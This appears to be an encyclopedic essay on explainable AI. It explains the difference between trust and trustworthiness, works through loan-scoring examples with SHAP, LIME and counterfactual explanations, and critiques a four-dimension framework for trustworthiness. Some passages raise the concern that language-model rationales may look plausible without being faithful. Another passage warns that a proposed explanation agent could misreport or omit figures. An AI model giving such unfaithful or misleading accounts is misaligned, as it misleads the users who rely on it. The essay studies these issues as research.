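# Trustworthiness as the goal of explainable AI

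## What explanation, trust and trustworthiness mean in AI

Explainable AI (XAI) is research on methods that make an AI system's outputs or workings understandable to people. Most of it concerns machine-learning models, which are programs that learn their rules from data instead of getting them from a programmer. Lenders use such models to score loan applicants, and American courts use them to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again.

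Trust is one of the most common reasons researchers want explanations of AI models. People hesitate to depend on a system they cannot understand, so an explanation should help them trust it. A more careful version of this idea is that an explanation should help make a system trustworthy, meaning that it deserves trust. The literature often uses these terms loosely, which matters because a claim about trust can be true while the matching claim about trustworthiness is false.

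### Why some models are black boxes

People can see the inputs and outputs of a black-box model but cannot follow how it gets from one to the other. According to Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, a model may be a black box because it is too complicated for any human to comprehend or because a company owns it and keeps it secret. COMPAS, a tool that American courts use in bail and parole decisions, is secret and also needs more than 130 factors for each person. A government could in principle make a company publish its model, but this would do little to help people understand a model that is too complicated to follow.

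Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, divide the problem of complexity further, into training opacity and inference opacity. Training opacity means that experts cannot say how the data produced the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Small changes to the data, even to the order of the examples, can produce a different model. Inference opacity means that experts cannot say why a given input leads to a given output. A model can be opaque even when nobody is hiding anything. An engineer could print out every parameter of a diagnostic model, perhaps millions of them, and a doctor who read the printout would not understand the model any better.

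According to *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025), a model looks opaque when too many of its steps matter for a person to follow them in a reasonable time. Opacity therefore depends partly on the reader. A model with forty rules might be clear to an analyst who has an afternoon to study it but opaque to an applicant who has two minutes at a bank counter.

### Understandable by design, or explained afterwards

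One response is to build models that people can follow in the first place, which Rudin calls interpretable models. Their designers restrict their form, for example by allowing only a few variables or by requiring the output to rise whenever a certain input rises. One model for predicting re-arrest consists of three if-then rules that use only a person's age and number of past crimes, so anyone can work out its prediction by hand.

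The alternative is to leave the black box as it is and add a post-hoc explanation afterwards. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) associates transparent models with the question "how does the model work?" and post-hoc explanations with "what else can the model tell me?" *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) gives the reasoning behind post-hoc methods. A simple model is its own best explanation, but a complex one needs a simpler "explanation model" that approximates it. Many of these approximations are local, which means they explain a single decision, such as why an applicant got a particular score. Global ones try to describe the model's behaviour as a whole.

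Rudin objects that an explanation model that approximates a black box must be wrong somewhere. If it matched the black box everywhere, nobody would need the black box. An explanation model that agrees with the black box on 90% of cases is wrong about the other 10%, and a person reading one explanation cannot tell whether their case is in that 10%. An explanation model can also match the black box's predictions while using different variables. For example, a black box might predict re-arrest from age and criminal history and never use race. Because race correlates with both, an explanation model could reproduce many of the predictions with a rule about race, and a defendant who read that rule would wrongly believe that the black box uses race.

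Hatherley and colleagues grant that post-hoc explanations only approximate how a model works, but think critics who object to this ask for too much. People rely on human experts whose stated reasons often do not match how they reached their judgements, and scientists learn from idealised models that are literally false. Whether an approximation is good enough probably depends on the job. A decent one can serve a doctor who wants to foresee how a diagnosis would change with a different blood result, but not a lawyer who needs to know whether a model used race.

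Researchers also disagree about whether interpretable models have to be less accurate. Lundberg and Lee start from the observation that the most accurate models for large datasets are often complex. Rudin calls the idea of a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for tables of meaningful variables, which is roughly the data a lender has.

### Three kinds of explanation, and a loan applicant

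Post-hoc explanations take many forms. A feature attribution gives each input (a "feature") a number for its contribution to the output. A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different to change the output. A written rationale is a language model's own account of why it gave its answer.

An invented loan applicant shows how an attribution works. A model gives every applicant a score between 0 and 1, higher being better. The average applicant scores 0.50 and this one scores 0.20. The attribution has three entries: income −0.20, debt −0.15, length of employment +0.05. They add up to −0.30, which is exactly the gap between the applicant and the average:

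0.50 − 0.20 − 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20

Income adds the most to the shortfall and debt somewhat less, while length of employment reduces it slightly. *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) gives the general form as f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + … + φ_M, where f(x) is the model's output for the applicant x, φ₀ is a reference output (often the average), and the other terms are the contributions of the M features.

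Lundberg and Lee's SHAP is a popular method for finding the contributions. It starts from the score one would expect knowing nothing about the applicant, here 0.50, then adds the features one at a time and records how far the expected score moves at each step. The order can matter, since a given debt may count for more once a low income is known, so SHAP averages each feature's contribution over every possible order (six orders for three features).

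The contributions are hard to interpret without the reference point. If the lender compared the applicant only with people who got loans, and those people averaged 0.70, the contributions would add up to −0.50 for the same applicant and the same model. Merrick and Taly therefore want whoever asks for the explanation to choose the comparison deliberately. An attribution also doesn't show whether the score is any good, because the contributions can add up perfectly even when the model is unfair or badly wrong about this applicant.

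A counterfactual explanation tells the applicant what would have changed the decision. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of a lender that refused a loan to a person earning £30,000 a year but would have offered one at £45,000. This explanation describes how the decision depended on facts about the applicant, not how the model works internally. Wachter and colleagues argue that it can help a person understand the decision, contest it, or get a better one next time. There is usually more than one such explanation. The natural choice is the smallest change that would reverse the decision, but it isn't much use if the applicant can't make that change, such as being ten years older.

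Written rationales are the easiest explanations to read and probably the hardest to verify. A language model might write that the same applicant's income is too low to carry the existing debt, which sounds right. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes plausibility, how convincing an explanation looks to people, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its decision. The paper argues that a language model writes its rationale by the same process that produces its predictions, without access to information about that process, and leaves open whether such rationales are faithful. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) also stresses that a fluent, persuasive explanation can miss the computations that influenced the answer.

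### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude toward a system, a willingness to depend on it when something is at stake. Trustworthiness is the property of the system that makes such trust deserved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same distinction for trust between people, and adds that ideally the people we trust will be trustworthy.

Trust requires having something at stake. Jacovi and Miller (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, illustrate this with credit scoring. A loan officer who relies on the score risks lending to someone who defaults, and an applicant risks an undeserved refusal or a higher interest rate. A visitor who only watches the scores may think they are accurate, but this is not trust, because the visitor loses nothing if they are wrong. A person may also trust the same party with one task and not with another, as *On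 the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) notes. The officer, for example, might trust the model on salaried applicants but not on the self-employed. Researchers disagree about how to define trust formally and whether it makes sense to speak of trusting a machine at all.

Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's output. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) likewise distinguishes trust, a willingness to accept vulnerability, from reliance, which is acting on advice. The two often go together, but people sometimes have to rely on a system they do not much trust, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) observe in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. For example, a loan officer may have to use a score she doubts because her bank requires it. The difference between trust and reliance complicates measuring trust, because questionnaires record people's stated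 attitudes, while decision logs record their actions. Miller (2022), in *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?*, calls these perceived and demonstrated trust, and counts reliance as demonstrated trust only when people can choose whether to rely on the machine.

Since trust is in the person and trustworthiness is in the system, any combination can occur. Miller sets out four of them, which look like this for the loan officer:

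| | The model deserves trust | The model does not deserve trust |
|---|---|---|
| The officer trusts it | Warranted trust: the officer depends on sound scores | Unwarranted trust: the officer depends on poor scores |
| The officer distrusts it | Unwarranted distrust: the officer disregards sound scores | Warranted distrust: the officer disregards poor scores |

*On the Relation of Trust and Explainability* (Kästner, Langer and colleagues, 2021) gives everyday examples of the two mismatches. In one, a judge puts great trust in a racist system for assessing defendants. In the other, an elderly person refuses to trust a navigation system despite knowing that it works very reliably. In the table, "distrust" means more than a lack of trust. The officer who distrusts the model believes that it will fail, whereas a colleague on their first day may have no belief about whether it will.

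Jacovi and Miller define "warranted" more strictly than the table suggests. For them, trust is warranted only when the system's trustworthiness causes it. If the loan model is excellent but the officer trusts it because the software looks expensive, the case belongs in the top left cell, but the trust is unwarranted because it would survive if someone secretly swapped in a worse model and kept the same screens. Researchers can therefore test whether trust is warranted by changing the quality of the system and checking whether people's trust changes with it.

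Appropriate reliance is the corresponding idea for behaviour. It means following the system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is under-reliance. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) works through what can happen when a person decides first and then sees advice that conflicts with the decision:

- The officer was right and the model wrong. Holding firm is correct, and switching is over-reliance.
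- The officer was wrong and the model right. Switching is correct, and holding firm is under-reliance.

When the officer's initial judgment matches the model's output, the final decision doesn't show whether the officer relied on the model.

A person can have warranted trust in a model without relying on it appropriately. Suppose the loan model is right about 90 applicants in 100, and the officer, who knows its record, follows it every time. The officer's trust rests on good evidence, but the officer also accepts ten wrong recommendations. Raees and Papangelis would not call this reliance appropriate, because the officer is merely complying. To do better, the officer needs a way to identify the ten errors. An explanation of each score might provide one, if it shows where the model has gone wrong.

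### Two questions about explanation and trust

The claim that explanation serves trust therefore raises two questions: whether explanations make people trust a system, and whether they make a system deserve trust. Kästner and colleagues separate these questions and point out that they need different kinds of evidence. Psychologists can use experiments to study what people come to feel or believe. Whether a person would be justified in believing that a system works is a question for epistemology, the theory of knowledge, and can't be settled by surveying people's feelings.

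The answers can differ for the same explanation. Suppose the attribution had shown that most of the applicant's shortfall came from their postcode. The officer would probably trust the model less, and with good reason. If we judged explanations by how much trust they produce, this one would be a failure, which seems perverse. Jacovi and Miller avoid that result by counting well-founded distrust of an untrustworthy system among the aims of XAI, along with making a system more trustworthy and increasing trust in a system that already is. *State over Tokens* (2025) warns of the reverse case, in which a language model's reasoning text looks rational and people may trust the answer more without better grounds for doing so.

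An explanation could make a system more deserving of trust by helping developers repair it, as in the postcode case, where they see the entry and fix the model. Kästner and colleagues allow a second way, in which the model stays the same. On their definition, a system is trustworthy to a particular person only if that person would be justified in believing that it works properly, and an accurate explanation can supply the justification. The same model could then be trustworthy to the engineer who built it but not to the loan officer who has only the score. Someone who thinks that trustworthiness depends on the system alone would accept that the repair makes the model more trustworthy, but not that the justification does.

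## The four-part proposal and the papers it grew from

In *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025) call trustworthiness the primary objective of explainability. They divide trustworthiness into four dimensions (explainability, stability, responsibility and human-centredness) and name the smaller properties each depends on. They credit the "primary objective" view to earlier surveys, which had adopted an aim from 2016. The earlier papers support that view less firmly than the citation suggests.

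### Trust as an aim in 2016

In *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME, a post-hoc method that explains single predictions of any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories). They start from the worry that people won't use a model they don't trust, and they separate trusting a prediction from trusting a model. A doctor who reads a model's prediction that a patient has flu must decide whether to act on it, while a hospital that might adopt the model must decide whether the model will behave reasonably in general. LIME helps the doctor by listing the symptoms that counted for and against flu. For the hospital, they propose a small, varied set of explained predictions.

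To explain how a classifier labelled a piece of text, LIME deletes random words from the text many times over and records the classifier's output for each damaged copy. Copies that are closer to the original get more weight. LIME then fits a simple model to these outputs, one that gives a weight to each of a few words and adds the weights up. Those weights are the explanation. In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

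L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

Here f is the classifier, πₓ measures closeness to the original text x, L measures how badly g matches f near x, and Ω measures how complicated g is. Lowering L tends to raise Ω, because a longer list of words usually matches the classifier better but is harder to read.

One of the paper's examples is a classifier that sorts newsgroup posts by whether they are about Christianity or atheism. It got 94% of the test posts right, which would tempt most people to trust it. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have no connection to either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier had learned a quirk of the dataset, so its test score was a poor guide to how it would do on other data. As with the postcode in the loan example, a good explanation lowers trust and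 shows the developers what to fix. When Ribeiro and colleagues write about turning an untrustworthy model into a trustworthy one, they mean repairs like this, such as removing misleading data.

Also in 2016, DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, invited proposals for a programme on explainable AI. It wanted methods that would let users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, the programme's web page at the time, explains that the department wanted these methods because it expected its forces to work with autonomous machines that could not explain their decisions. Trust was only one of the three things the agency asked for, and it had to be appropriate. An operator who trusted a faulty system because its explanations read well would not meet the aim.

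### Trustworthiness in the later surveys

Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, reviewed about 400 publications. They quote a definition of XAI in nearly the same words as DARPA's call and object that it is incomplete, because it mentions understanding and trust but leaves out other reasons for wanting explanations. Their own list has nine goals:

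- trustworthiness
- causality (finding possible causes in the data)
- transferability (reusing a model, or what people learn from it, on another problem)
- informativeness (giving people information that supports their decisions)
- confidence (knowing how reliably the model works)
- fairness
- accessibility (letting non-experts take part in developing a model)
- interactivity
- privacy awareness

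They report that "several authors agree" on trustworthiness as the primary aim of explainable AI, and cite two works, but they have doubts. They define trustworthiness as confidence that a model will act as intended on a given problem, and think it is hard to quantify. They add that a model can be trustworthy without being explainable, and that making people trust a model is not the same as explaining it.

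They also sort the papers they reviewed by goal. Nine pursue trustworthiness, fifty pursue transferability, and more than a hundred pursue informativeness. These counts make it hard to claim that the field had already agreed on trustworthiness as its main goal. The counts don't settle what XAI is ultimately for, though, since a researcher who extracts information from a model may want it for the sake of trust without saying so.

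The survey by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues seems to go too far in saying that trustworthiness should certainly be a property of any explainable model. The newsgroup classifier is a counterexample, because LIME explained it well enough to show that nobody should trust it.

Rojat, Puget and colleagues (2021) come closer to the "primary objective" view in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) on Time Series Data*, which covers data that vary over time, such as heart traces and sensor readings. They list eight purposes of explanation and connect them in a graph, and seven of the eight reappear in the four-part proposal. They write that most of the methods they cover aim to provide trustworthiness, and that explanations "naturally bring trustworthiness" because they help people understand the model. That sentence appears under the heading "User Trust", so it probably concerns users' attitude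 toward the model more than a property of the model itself.

Even so, they conclude that XAI can do more than facilitate trustworthiness and could, for example, lead to training practices that make models more robust. They also warn that most existing methods cannot establish that a model is stable or robust. If a little noise in the input would radically change what the model does, an explanation of one output holds only for that case.

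In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Ali, Abuhmed and colleagues (2023) examined 410 articles from 2016 to 2022. They write that a primary goal of XAI is to obtain models that humans can interpret, and they give trust as one reason for wanting such models. They count fairness, robustness, interpretability and explainability among the things that make a model trustworthy, and describe XAI tools as an "essential but insufficient step" in deciding whether to trust a system. For instance, they say that Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the parts of an image that influenced a neural network, does not guarantee that the network is fit for medical diagnosis.

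Paterakis and colleagues cite the second and third of these surveys for the claim that trustworthiness is the primary objective. Rojat and colleagues support the claim loosely, and Ali and colleagues name a different goal. Javier Del Ser and Natalia Díaz-Rodríguez co-wrote all three surveys, so the surveys are not independent. It would be safer to say that trustworthiness is a common aim of XAI, and that researchers who list several aims don't always put it first.

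### The four dimensions and their links

The four dimensions are part of a larger plan that Paterakis and colleagues call Holistic Explainable AI. Most XAI methods explain a model's outputs, but this plan is to explain every stage of the analysis, from the data to the quality of the finished model, and to tailor each explanation to the reader's expertise.

The proposal defines explainability as the process of giving people an explanation that is accurate and easy to understand, and stability as the ability to be robust and reproducible. It defines a model as responsible if it incorporates and upholds the values, morals and ethics of society, and a system as human-centred if it takes account of the user's expertise, needs and goals.

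Eight smaller properties feed into these dimensions, two for each:

| Dimension | Smaller property | Link | Meaning of the property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainability | Interpretability | The dimension requires it | People can easily understand the model's behaviour as presented |
| Explainability | Completeness | It increases the dimension | The description of the model's behaviour is accurate |
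| Stability | Robustness | It helps provide the dimension | The system works correctly under uncertainty, such as small changes to the input |
| Stability | Reproducibility | It helps provide the dimension | The system gets similar results under specific conditions |
| Responsibility | Fairness | The dimension requires it | The system's predictions are unbiased and favour no population |
| Responsibility | Accountability | It increases the dimension | People can determine whether a decision met specific standards, and hold someone responsible if it did not |
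| Human-centredness | Holisticness | It increases the dimension | The explanation covers the whole process that led to the result |
| Human-centredness | Interactivity | It increases the dimension | The system can interact with the user, for example by answering questions |

The paper doesn't define the links, but their ordinary meanings are clear enough. If a dimension requires a property, nothing else can make up for the property's absence. If a property increases a dimension, more of the property means more of the dimension, but the dimension can exist with little of it. Stability just means robustness and reproducibility together.

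The loan applicant who scored 0.20 received an attribution with one number each for income, debt and length of employment. Most applicants could understand those three numbers after a short introduction, so the explanation is fairly interpretable. If the lender replaced them with a printout of every parameter in the model, the description would be as complete as possible, but the applicant couldn't understand it, so explainability would be lost altogether. If the lender instead kept the three numbers but didn't mention that debt counts more heavily against applicants with low incomes, the explanation would be incomplete but would still explain something.

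Responsibility works the same way. A lender whose model marks down applicants from one ethnic group can't make up for it by keeping excellent records of who approved what. If the model is fair but the records are poor, then under the scheme, the lender is still responsible to a degree, but less than it could be. This seems generous, because when nobody can find out whether a refusal followed the lender's own rules, the lender may not be acting responsibly at all. One could argue that responsibility requires accountability too.

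To check stability, the lender would need to confirm that rounding the applicant's income to the nearest hundred pounds doesn't move the score from 0.20 to 0.60, and that the same application gets a similar score if the lender runs it again tomorrow. A model can easily pass the second check and fail the first.

The lender could make the system more human-centred by letting the applicant ask questions, such as what would happen if they paid off half the debt. It could also make the explanation more holistic by covering more than the score, including where the data came from and how often the model had been wrong about similar people. But a more holistic explanation doesn't always help. An applicant with two minutes at a bank counter may want less information, and the authors warn elsewhere in the paper that too much information overloads people.

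The diagram's links don't always match the definitions. The definition requires an explanation to be both accurate and easy to understand, and an appendix repeats that a good explanation needs both interpretability and completeness. In the diagram, however, completeness increases explainability but isn't required for it. This weaker link is probably better, because post-hoc explanations are only approximations and strictly requiring completeness would rule out nearly all of them. LIME's formula also suggests a link that the diagram lacks. It trades off how closely an explanation matches the model against how simple the explanation is, so raising completeness may lower interpretability.

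The step from the four dimensions to trustworthiness is more controversial. Paterakis and colleagues write that trustworthiness first needs explainability, and they caption the diagram as showing what people need to trust AI systems. If trustworthiness requires explainability and explainability requires interpretability, then no model can be trustworthy unless people can understand its behaviour. This contradicts Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, who allow for trustworthy models that are not explainable. Paterakis and colleagues cite their paper on other points but don't argue against this view.

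### From good explanations to trustworthiness

A second mapping connects the four dimensions to ten qualities of good explanations, which the authors draw from social science, research on human-computer interaction and user studies. It also assigns each quality to the part of the system that should deliver it. There are six such parts:

- **Data:** what the dataset contains and what is wrong with it.
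- **Analysis set-up:** what the model will predict, and how the developers will judge it.
- **Learning process:** how training went.
- **Model output:** why the model made its predictions, which is the usual business of XAI.
- **Model quality:** how accurate and fair the model is, and where it makes mistakes.
- **Communication channel:** a language-model agent that passes all this on to the user.

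| Quality of the explanation | Dimensions it supports | Part that delivers it |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive (why this decision and not another), causal and truthful | Explainability, stability | Model output |
| Helps users calibrate their trust | Responsibility | Model quality |
| Fits the user's background, needs and goals | Human-centredness | Agent |
| Gives relevant information without overload | Explainability, human-centredness | Agent |
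| Supports human decisions instead of replacing them | Responsibility, human-centredness | Agent |
| Works as a conversation | Explainability, human-centredness | Agent |
| Allows repeated use over time | Explainability, human-centredness | Agent |
| Improves the user's mental model (their own picture of how the system works) | Explainability, human-centredness | All |
| Visual | Explainability | All |
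| Covers the whole process | Human-centredness, responsibility, stability | All |

Seven of the ten qualities support human-centredness and six support explainability, but only three support responsibility and two support stability. This is roughly what one would expect, since a better explanation can easily make a system more explainable, but it's much less clear how it could make a model less sensitive to noise.

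The argument for stability is the weakest part of the mapping. According to Paterakis and colleagues, the plan provides robustness mainly by showing users how reliable and how uncertain the predictions are. Suppose the lender's software warns the loan officer that scores for self-employed applicants swing widely with small changes in reported income. The warning helps the officer treat those scores with caution, but the model is just as fragile as before. Contrastive explanations might help developers find the fragile cases, but the developers would still have to fix them.

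The case for reproducibility is better. The proposal would have the system disclose how the developers built and tested the model, including the settings they chose. Another team needs that information to repeat an analysis and check whether the results match.

It is also odd that helping users calibrate their trust is one of ten qualities under only one of the four dimensions, responsibility. Calibrated trust should lead to appropriate reliance and is close to what DARPA meant by appropriate trust, so one might expect it near the top of a scheme about trustworthiness.

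The mapping gives little specific support to the plan's most distinctive idea, explaining the whole workflow. The data, the analysis set-up and the learning process appear only in the three rows marked "all". Five of the ten qualities depend only on the agent, which the authors have proposed but not built.

### The question bank and the agent

To make the plan more concrete, Paterakis and colleagues compiled 112 questions that users might ask about an AI system, building partly on a list of 20 by Ali and colleagues. For each question, they give the methods that could answer it and the users who would benefit: domain experts such as doctors or loan officers, data analysts, and data scientists.

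The loan officer might ask which small, plausible changes to an application would change the prediction, which a counterfactual explanation would answer. An analyst might ask which errors the model makes most often. A data scientist might ask whether the model's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the applicants it gives a 70% chance of repaying do repay. Some questions are harder to answer from inside the software, such as whether the measure of success fits the goals of the business.

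The paper then used the bank to score existing software. For each part of the workflow, it took the best tool in each of four categories: open-source and commercial XAI tools, and open-source and commercial tools for automated machine learning, which choose and tune models with little expert help. Even the best tools answered only a small share of the questions. XAI tools did best on model outputs, as one would expect, and most tools offered little on how to improve the data or the model.

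These scores measure coverage, so a tool gets credit if it can address a question, whether or not anyone understands the answer. The authors also wrote the list to fit their own plan, so tools with narrower purposes unsurprisingly fall short of it. The results chart compares the existing tools with the proposed system, although that system has no implementation, according to the paper's limitations section.

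Three of the five authors (Paterakis, Papoutsoglou and Tsamardinos) work at JADBio, an automated machine-learning company. The other two work at the Honda Research Institute Europe, which partly funded the project. The paper declares no competing interests, but it cites a paper led by Tsamardinos among its examples of commercial automated tools that explain data. A company that sells automated analysis has an interest in the idea that trustworthy AI needs explanations at every stage of such an analysis, though that doesn't make the proposal wrong.

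The agent is a language model with access to other software. Once a user starts an analysis, the system sends the agent everything it records about the data, settings, training and results. The agent answers questions at the user's level, remembers earlier conversations and can search the web for documentation. It can also run code to produce a new explanation on request.

The agent would be most useful for problems that can be seen only by combining information from several stages. Suppose that 5 borrowers in 100 default. A model that predicts that everyone will repay is 95% accurate but useless to the lender. To spot this, the agent would need to know both that defaults are rare, from the data, and that the developers measured success by accuracy, from the set-up, since neither fact is alarming by itself.

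Such an agent has one advantage over a language model that explains its own answers, because much of what it reports would come from calculations by other software, and a suspicious user could compare its account with the original figures. The agent could still misreport those figures or leave out the important one, and domain experts, who need the agent most, are the least able to check. Paterakis and colleagues recognise part of this problem and call for user studies on how well such agents resist hallucination (making things up). But they also list as a benefit that users would trust the system faster if it remembered the conversation, which is a benefit only if the system deserves that trust.

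### Problems with the scheme as a theory

The definition of trustworthiness is the most problematic. Paterakis and colleagues define it as "the ability of the system to be trusted by the user", and in an appendix they define trust as the extent to which users are willing to rely on a system's outputs. Under these definitions, a system is trustworthy if it can make users willing to rely on it. Loan software with a polished interface could meet that standard even if its model were bad.

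This result is surely unintended, since the paper warns against trusting a system too much as well as too little. On a more charitable reading, a system has the ability to be trusted when trusting it would be justified. Trustworthiness is then a property of the system again, but the definition leaves open what would justify the trust, so the four dimensions have to specify it.

The links mean different things under the two readings. Under the first, robustness contributes to trustworthiness only if it makes users more willing to rely on the system, and it's hard to see how it could if they never notice it. Under the second, robustness and fairness matter even if no user notices them.

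Another problem is that the diagram omits predictive accuracy. A loan model that gives every applicant a score of 0.50 would satisfy all eight properties almost perfectly, but its scores wouldn't help the lender distinguish good borrowers from bad ones. Anyone can understand the model, and one sentence describes it completely. It gives the same output every time and doesn't react to small errors in the input. It favours no group over another. The lender can document the whole process, name the person in charge and answer any question about it.

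Paterakis and colleagues could reply that they define robustness as working "correctly" under uncertainty, which a useless model doesn't do. They also write that AI must be accurate to gain acceptance, and they discuss accuracy at length under model quality. But a lender who used the diagram as a checklist would have to infer accuracy from the word "correctly" in the definition of robustness, even though most people would ask about accuracy first.

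The four-part proposal also leaves out privacy and security as dimensions. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues include privacy among their nine goals and, alongside fairness and accountability, among the principles of responsible AI. The proposal cites them for its dimension of responsibility but keeps only fairness and accountability. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues also point out that explanations can harm privacy, because an explanation of what a model has learned may reveal something about the people in its training data. For example, a lender that explained a refusal by showing the records of similar past borrowers would expose those borrowers' information.

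The scheme can't represent such a conflict, because every link in it is positive. Yet the paper mentions several conflicts, such as the one between fairness and accuracy. The diagram therefore doesn't help someone decide how much accuracy to give up for fairness, or how much detail to leave out for clarity.

The scheme also changes the meaning of terms from the papers it builds on:

| Source | Stability | Robustness |
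|---|---|---|
| Rojat and colleagues | Small disturbances that occur naturally, such as sensor noise, do not mislead the model | The model withstands disturbances that people may have created on purpose |
| Ali and colleagues | A procedure gives comparable explanations for similar inputs | Small changes to the input do not dramatically change the system's behaviour |
| Paterakis and colleagues | The system is robust and reproducible | The system works correctly under uncertainty, such as small changes to the input |

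Rojat and colleagues illustrate their distinction with self-driving cars. Stability concerns a stop sign that happens to have a white sticker on it, and robustness concerns a sign that an attacker has altered too subtly for people to notice. The two need different tests because a tester can estimate how often ordinary stickers cause mistakes, but an attacker will look for the one alteration that works. The four-part proposal puts robustness inside stability and doesn't separate accidents from attacks. A lender could therefore check for typing errors, find none that matter and declare the model stable, even though an applicant who knows how to word an application can still fool it. Ali and colleagues use "stability" to describe explanations instead. Because the papers use the term differently, a result about stability in one can't be assumed to hold in another.

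The definition of responsibility has a similar but smaller problem. The proposal credits it to Rojat and colleagues, who don't define the term. The definition's wording is much closer to that of Ali and colleagues, who say a responsible model must take account of societal values, morals and ethics.

The links are still proposals. In their limitations section, Paterakis and colleagues describe the approach as untested and say they have not validated it through user studies or surveys. It applies mainly to models that learn from labelled examples in tables or images, so it may not carry over to systems such as chatbots. They cite many user studies, but those measured how explanations affect people's understanding, trust and performance. The studies did not test whether, for example, accountability increases responsibility, or whether a system that lacks one of the four dimensions is less trustworthy.

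The paper sketches an evaluation strategy meant to cover all four dimensions. It suggests measuring explainability by how well people perform a task and how closely explanations match the model, and human-centredness through user studies. The strategy includes no measures for stability or responsibility, and the paper lists measuring overall trustworthiness as an open problem.

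## Other ways of relating explainability to trustworthiness in reviews, standards and law

The four-part proposal treats trustworthiness as the purpose of explanations, and explainability as one of the four components of trustworthiness. Longo, Brcic and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0*, a manifesto by nineteen researchers on 27 open problems, found both claims in the literature. They also found a third claim, that XAI changes people's beliefs about whether a system is trustworthy. They blame loose vocabulary for these differing claims, and think researchers must agree on what "trustworthiness" means before anyone can say how XAI relates to it.

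Some researchers treat explainability as the basis for everything else a responsible system needs, while others see trust as one of many things that explanations might provide.

### A means, a component, or both

Suppose a lender's model passes thorough tests for accuracy, fairness and stability but gives no explanations. The model falls short by definition if explainability is a component of trustworthiness, but it may be fully trustworthy if explanation is only a means to trustworthiness, because the lender used testing instead.

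The two views also call for different evidence. An experiment could show that explanations fail as a means to trustworthiness, for instance if developers who had them found no more faults than developers who didn't. Whether explainability is a component of trustworthiness depends on what one means by trustworthiness, which no experiment can settle. Someone can consistently hold both views, but they need to distinguish them. Otherwise they may treat "explanations make systems more trustworthy" as a finding when they have made it true by definition.

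Longo and colleagues treat XAI as both one of the requirements for trustworthy AI and a means to it. They say it must contribute towards trustworthiness, though they think it isn't enough alone. Javier Del Ser co-wrote both their manifesto and all three surveys behind the four-part proposal, so the manifesto's support for the "means" view is not independent of the surveys' support.

The manifesto also recommends that explanations justify a system's reliability as well as describe how it works. The loan officer would see the attribution together with evidence that the model is accurate, lawful and fair. This seems right, since an attribution can add up perfectly for a bad model. The details are less convincing. Longo and colleagues write that explaining an inaccurate or unfair model is sometimes not worth much effort, but they also suggest that less trustworthy systems should come with longer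 justifications of their decisions. A long justification from a bad model could easily persuade people to follow it. Developers may also need explanations most when a model is bad, as with the newsgroup classifier that relied on the word "Posting".

Reviews also disagree about which concept contains which. *Explainable AI the Latest Advancements and New Trends* (2025) treats explainability as part of transparency, and transparency as one of the main requirements of ethical AI. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2024) makes explainability and trust parts of responsible AI, whereas the four-part proposal makes responsibility a part of trustworthiness. The 2024 review also lists human-centredness as a requirement for explainable AI, while Paterakis and colleagues place the two at the same level. These differences mostly reflect the choice of umbrella term rather than disagreement about AI.

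### Explainability as the foundation

Baker and Xiang (2023), in *Explainable AI is Responsible AI*, make the strongest claim for explainability, calling it "an essential foundation for every pillar" of responsible AI. They describe responsible AI as applying ethics to how people develop and use AI, with fairness, robustness, transparency, accountability, privacy and safety as its pillars. Earlier reviews made explainability another pillar alongside these.

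Their reasons differ from pillar to pillar. Explanations help people assess whether a model is fair, robust and safe, so that developers can improve it where necessary. Explanations also help people understand decisions, which supports accountability in fields such as finance and law. For privacy, the argument is that developers can combine XAI with privacy-preserving techniques without giving up the other requirements. This shows that explanation and privacy are compatible, but not that privacy depends on explanation.

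Calling explainability a "foundation" seems too strong even for fairness and robustness. An auditor can compare how often a lender refuses equally creditworthy applicants from two ethnic groups without explaining any scores. The auditor can also test robustness by rounding everyone's income to the nearest hundred pounds and counting how many scores change a lot. Explanations are still valuable because they would help the auditor find out why the refusal rates differ.

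Some explanations are also misleading, and so are not a sound foundation. Baker and Xiang themselves describe a problem with partial dependence plots, which show how a model's average output changes as one input changes. Suppose a longer time in the same job raises the scores of half the applicants and lowers those of the other half by the same amount. The average stays the same, so the plot is flat, and an auditor might conclude that length of employment has no effect. Plotting a separate line for each applicant would reveal the two groups, but with thousands of applicants the lines become too crowded to read.

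A weaker version of the claim, that explanations are useful for checking several of the pillars, is more plausible. Whether they are useful enough to be worth producing probably depends on the pillar.

### Trust as one aim among many

In *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021) start from the people who want explanations and distinguish five groups: users, developers, affected parties, deployers (who put a system to use) and regulators. In the loan example, the officer is a user, the applicant is an affected party and the bank is the deployer.

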